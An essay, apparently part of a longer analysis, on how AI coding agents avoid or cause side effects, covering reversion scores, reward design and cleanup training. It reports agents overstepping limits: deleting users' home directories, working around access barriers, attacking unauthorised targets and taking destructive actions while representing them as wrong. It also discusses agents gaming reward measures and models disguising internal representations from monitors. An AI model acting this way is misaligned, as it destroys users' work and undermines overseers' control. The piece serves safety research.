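GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test, but when it had to undo its own work, it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. The second test is harder, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the model had learned to leave a user's edits alone while writing code, yet it mostly failed to protect them while cleaning up. These scores fit a doubt that Krakovna and colleagues raised in 2018 about whether an agent would learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from human oversight. They expected the outcome to depend on how varied the training situations were.

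The last two rows also show that GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at removing its own changes but only slightly better at protecting the user's. If a perfect reversion requires preserving the user's work, GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved that work in 53% of runs but correctly reverted its own changes in only about a third of those, compared with about nine-tenths for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still fell short of a perfect reversion in 48% of runs, and it lost some of the user's work in nearly all of them (43 of the 48 points). A developer who plans to tell GPT-5.5 to "undo everything you did" after a long session should therefore commit their own edits first.

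### GPT-5.6 without the extra caution

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI relied on training instead of extra cautionary prompts, and also wanted the models to be more autonomous. Sol's overwrite score was close to GPT-5.5's, and the two models scored the same on the combined measure, which also requires finishing the task.

A measure that counts only tasks finished without overwriting data can hide a change in the kind of failure. Suppose one model avoids overwrites in 90 of 100 tasks and finishes 70 of those, while a second avoids them in 88 and finishes 70 of those. Both score 70, but the second overwrites data in two more tasks, which the user may find much worse than leaving two tasks unfinished.

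About two weeks after OpenAI published these results, users began to report that Sol had deleted their home directories. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the missing prompts were to blame. The test covered overwritten edits, whereas these deletions came from a mistaken path.

A warning about overwriting data might not have helped, because an agent that thinks a folder is its own scratch space has no reason to apply it. An instruction to print the full path before any recursive delete might have helped. To find out, OpenAI could give Sol several thousand tasks that need a temporary home directory, include the old prompts in half of them, and compare the number of wrong deletions. It would also need to run GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, since nobody has published how often the older model makes this mistake.

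The reversion scores had already shown how little carefulness in one situation can carry over to another, which is a reason not to treat a good overwrite score as proof that an agent is generally careful with files.

### The pull towards finishing

Rewards for finishing a task can work against all of this training. Suppose an agent meets a refusal, such as a locked branch. A workaround has a chance *p* of completing the task, which earns 1. The grader notices an unauthorised workaround with probability *q* and subtracts *c*. Stopping to report the problem earns *h*. Training then favours the workaround when

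*p* − *q* × *c* > *h*.

Suppose a workaround succeeds 60% of the time and success earns 1 point. If the grader detects the workaround 30% of the time and subtracts 1 point, and stopping earns nothing, the workaround has an expected reward of 0.3 and the agent learns to use it. The developer could raise the penalty above 2, improve the grader, or give more than 0.3 for a well-explained stop. If stopping earns too much, however, the agent may give up on hard tasks it could have completed properly.

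OpenAI has not published its rewards in this much detail. It reports that Sol could be "overly persistent in pursuing user goals", and suspects that this partly explains why serious misbehaviour increased from GPT-5.5 to Sol. The effect could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence. A company that tells its agent never to give up may therefore be weakening the agent's training to stop at a barrier.

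OpenAI later measured this tendency by starting each run just after the model had hit a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI switched off the surrounding safeguards.

In a harder test, OpenAI gave both models extremely difficult hacking exercises and placed an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned exercise only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other tasks, and that it built no practice environments for this test. If the result holds outside tests, a capable model can learn to accept failing a task rather than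 take unauthorised actions.

### Astra and training on principles

Besides giving Astra practice with conflicting edits, OpenAI had the model work through many varied examples of how the Model Spec applies to real situations. OpenAI also taught it what common sense looks like when an agent acts on its own, and trained it to be careful with consequential actions. The company wanted the model's judgement to carry over to situations the training didn't include.

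This is a reasonable response to the narrowness of the earlier method, since nobody can simulate every way an agent might damage shared work. Astra's lower rate of serious flags in simulated Codex use and its results in the tests with barriers, which OpenAI wrote after training, are both consistent with success. But OpenAI changed much else for Astra, including its pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, so these results can't show how much the examples from the Model Spec contributed.

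In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, a more explicit ban on internet access cut Astra's attacks on outside targets from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. An instruction such as "don't touch anything outside this project" therefore probably helps, even with a well-trained model.

### When the model recognises the line it crosses

A model can also take a destructive action even while it internally represents that action as wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes text, and concluded that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

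"Aware" has a limited meaning here. Researchers can find activation patterns that tend to appear when text involves rule-breaking, and check whether the same patterns appear as the model issues a destructive command. A match alone doesn't establish that the model feels guilty or wants to do harm, or that the pattern influences the action.

Anthropic looked into that influence in its earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a "dual role" for these patterns. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card, the patterns promoted the destructive action at moderate strength and led the model to refuse at high strength. If so, developers can't simply suppress the patterns, because doing so might also remove the refusals.

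The finding matters more for overeager actions than for honest mistakes. Explaining the rule again may do little if the model already represents the action as a violation. Training has to change what the model does next, perhaps by rewarding it for stopping to ask. A harness could also pause the agent when it detects that representation. This would probably miss the home-directory deletions, since a model that believes it is removing its own temporary folder would not represent the action as a violation.

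Using the pattern as a training signal would be riskier. If a developer rewarded the model for showing less of it, the model might learn to represent its actions differently and keep deleting things, and the monitor would no longer detect the deletions. OpenAI has a similar concern about models' written reasoning and is looking for training methods that keep it informative without giving models an incentive to disguise it.

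### Rewarding the whole final state

Developers have published little about training agents to clean up. OpenAI's reversion scores concern changes in a coding workspace, so they don't show whether an agent would shut down a rented server, revoke a token or stop a background process. RepoClean tests how well models remove obsolete code, but it doesn't train them to do so. The problem isn't new. Amodei and colleagues wanted the cleaning robot in their example to throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside, because a phone probably belongs to someone.

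A developer could score the whole final state, using the before-and-after count of collateral changes and leftovers:

*reward* = *T* − *β* × *C* − *κ* × *L*

*T* is the reward for the task, *C* is the number of collateral changes, *L* is the number of leftovers, and *β* and *κ* are their weights. Take the earlier example of an agent that tested a database migration, discarded a developer's edit and left three things behind. With *T* = 1, *β* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.05, its possible endings score as follows:

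| How the task ends | *C* | *L* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent discards the edit and cleans up nothing | 1 | 3 | 0.35 |
| It then deletes every branch except "main" and "migration-fix" | 2 | 2 | −0.10 |
| It keeps the edit and cleans up nothing | 0 | 3 | 0.85 |
| It keeps the edit and removes only its own three items | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Careful cleanup scores highest here and indiscriminate cleanup scores lowest. A score based only on whether the migration was finished would give all four endings a 1.

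The two weights also determine how sure an agent should be before it deletes something. If an item has probability *p* of being the agent's own leftover, deleting it adds *κ* to the reward with probability *p* and subtracts *β* otherwise. Deletion therefore raises the expected reward only when *p* is greater than *β*/(*β* + *κ*), which is about 91% with these weights. An agent that keeps a record of what it creates can easily be that sure about its own items, so this reward would also encourage it to keep one.

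The developer would need a simulated project with simulated colleagues, and a complete inventory before and after each run. To avoid blaming the agent for a colleague's changes, the developer could run the same simulation without the agent and compare the two final inventories. The result the agent was asked to produce must not count against it, or the agent would have a reason to undo it. The comparison is less exact when colleagues react to what the agent does, because their later changes then differ between the two runs.

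Agents would also find ways to score well without behaving well. An agent could leave a server running in a region that the inventory doesn't cover. It could also avoid leaving a copy of the database behind by running its experiments on the shared original. If nothing goes wrong during the run, the agent earns the full reward, so training teaches it to take that risk.
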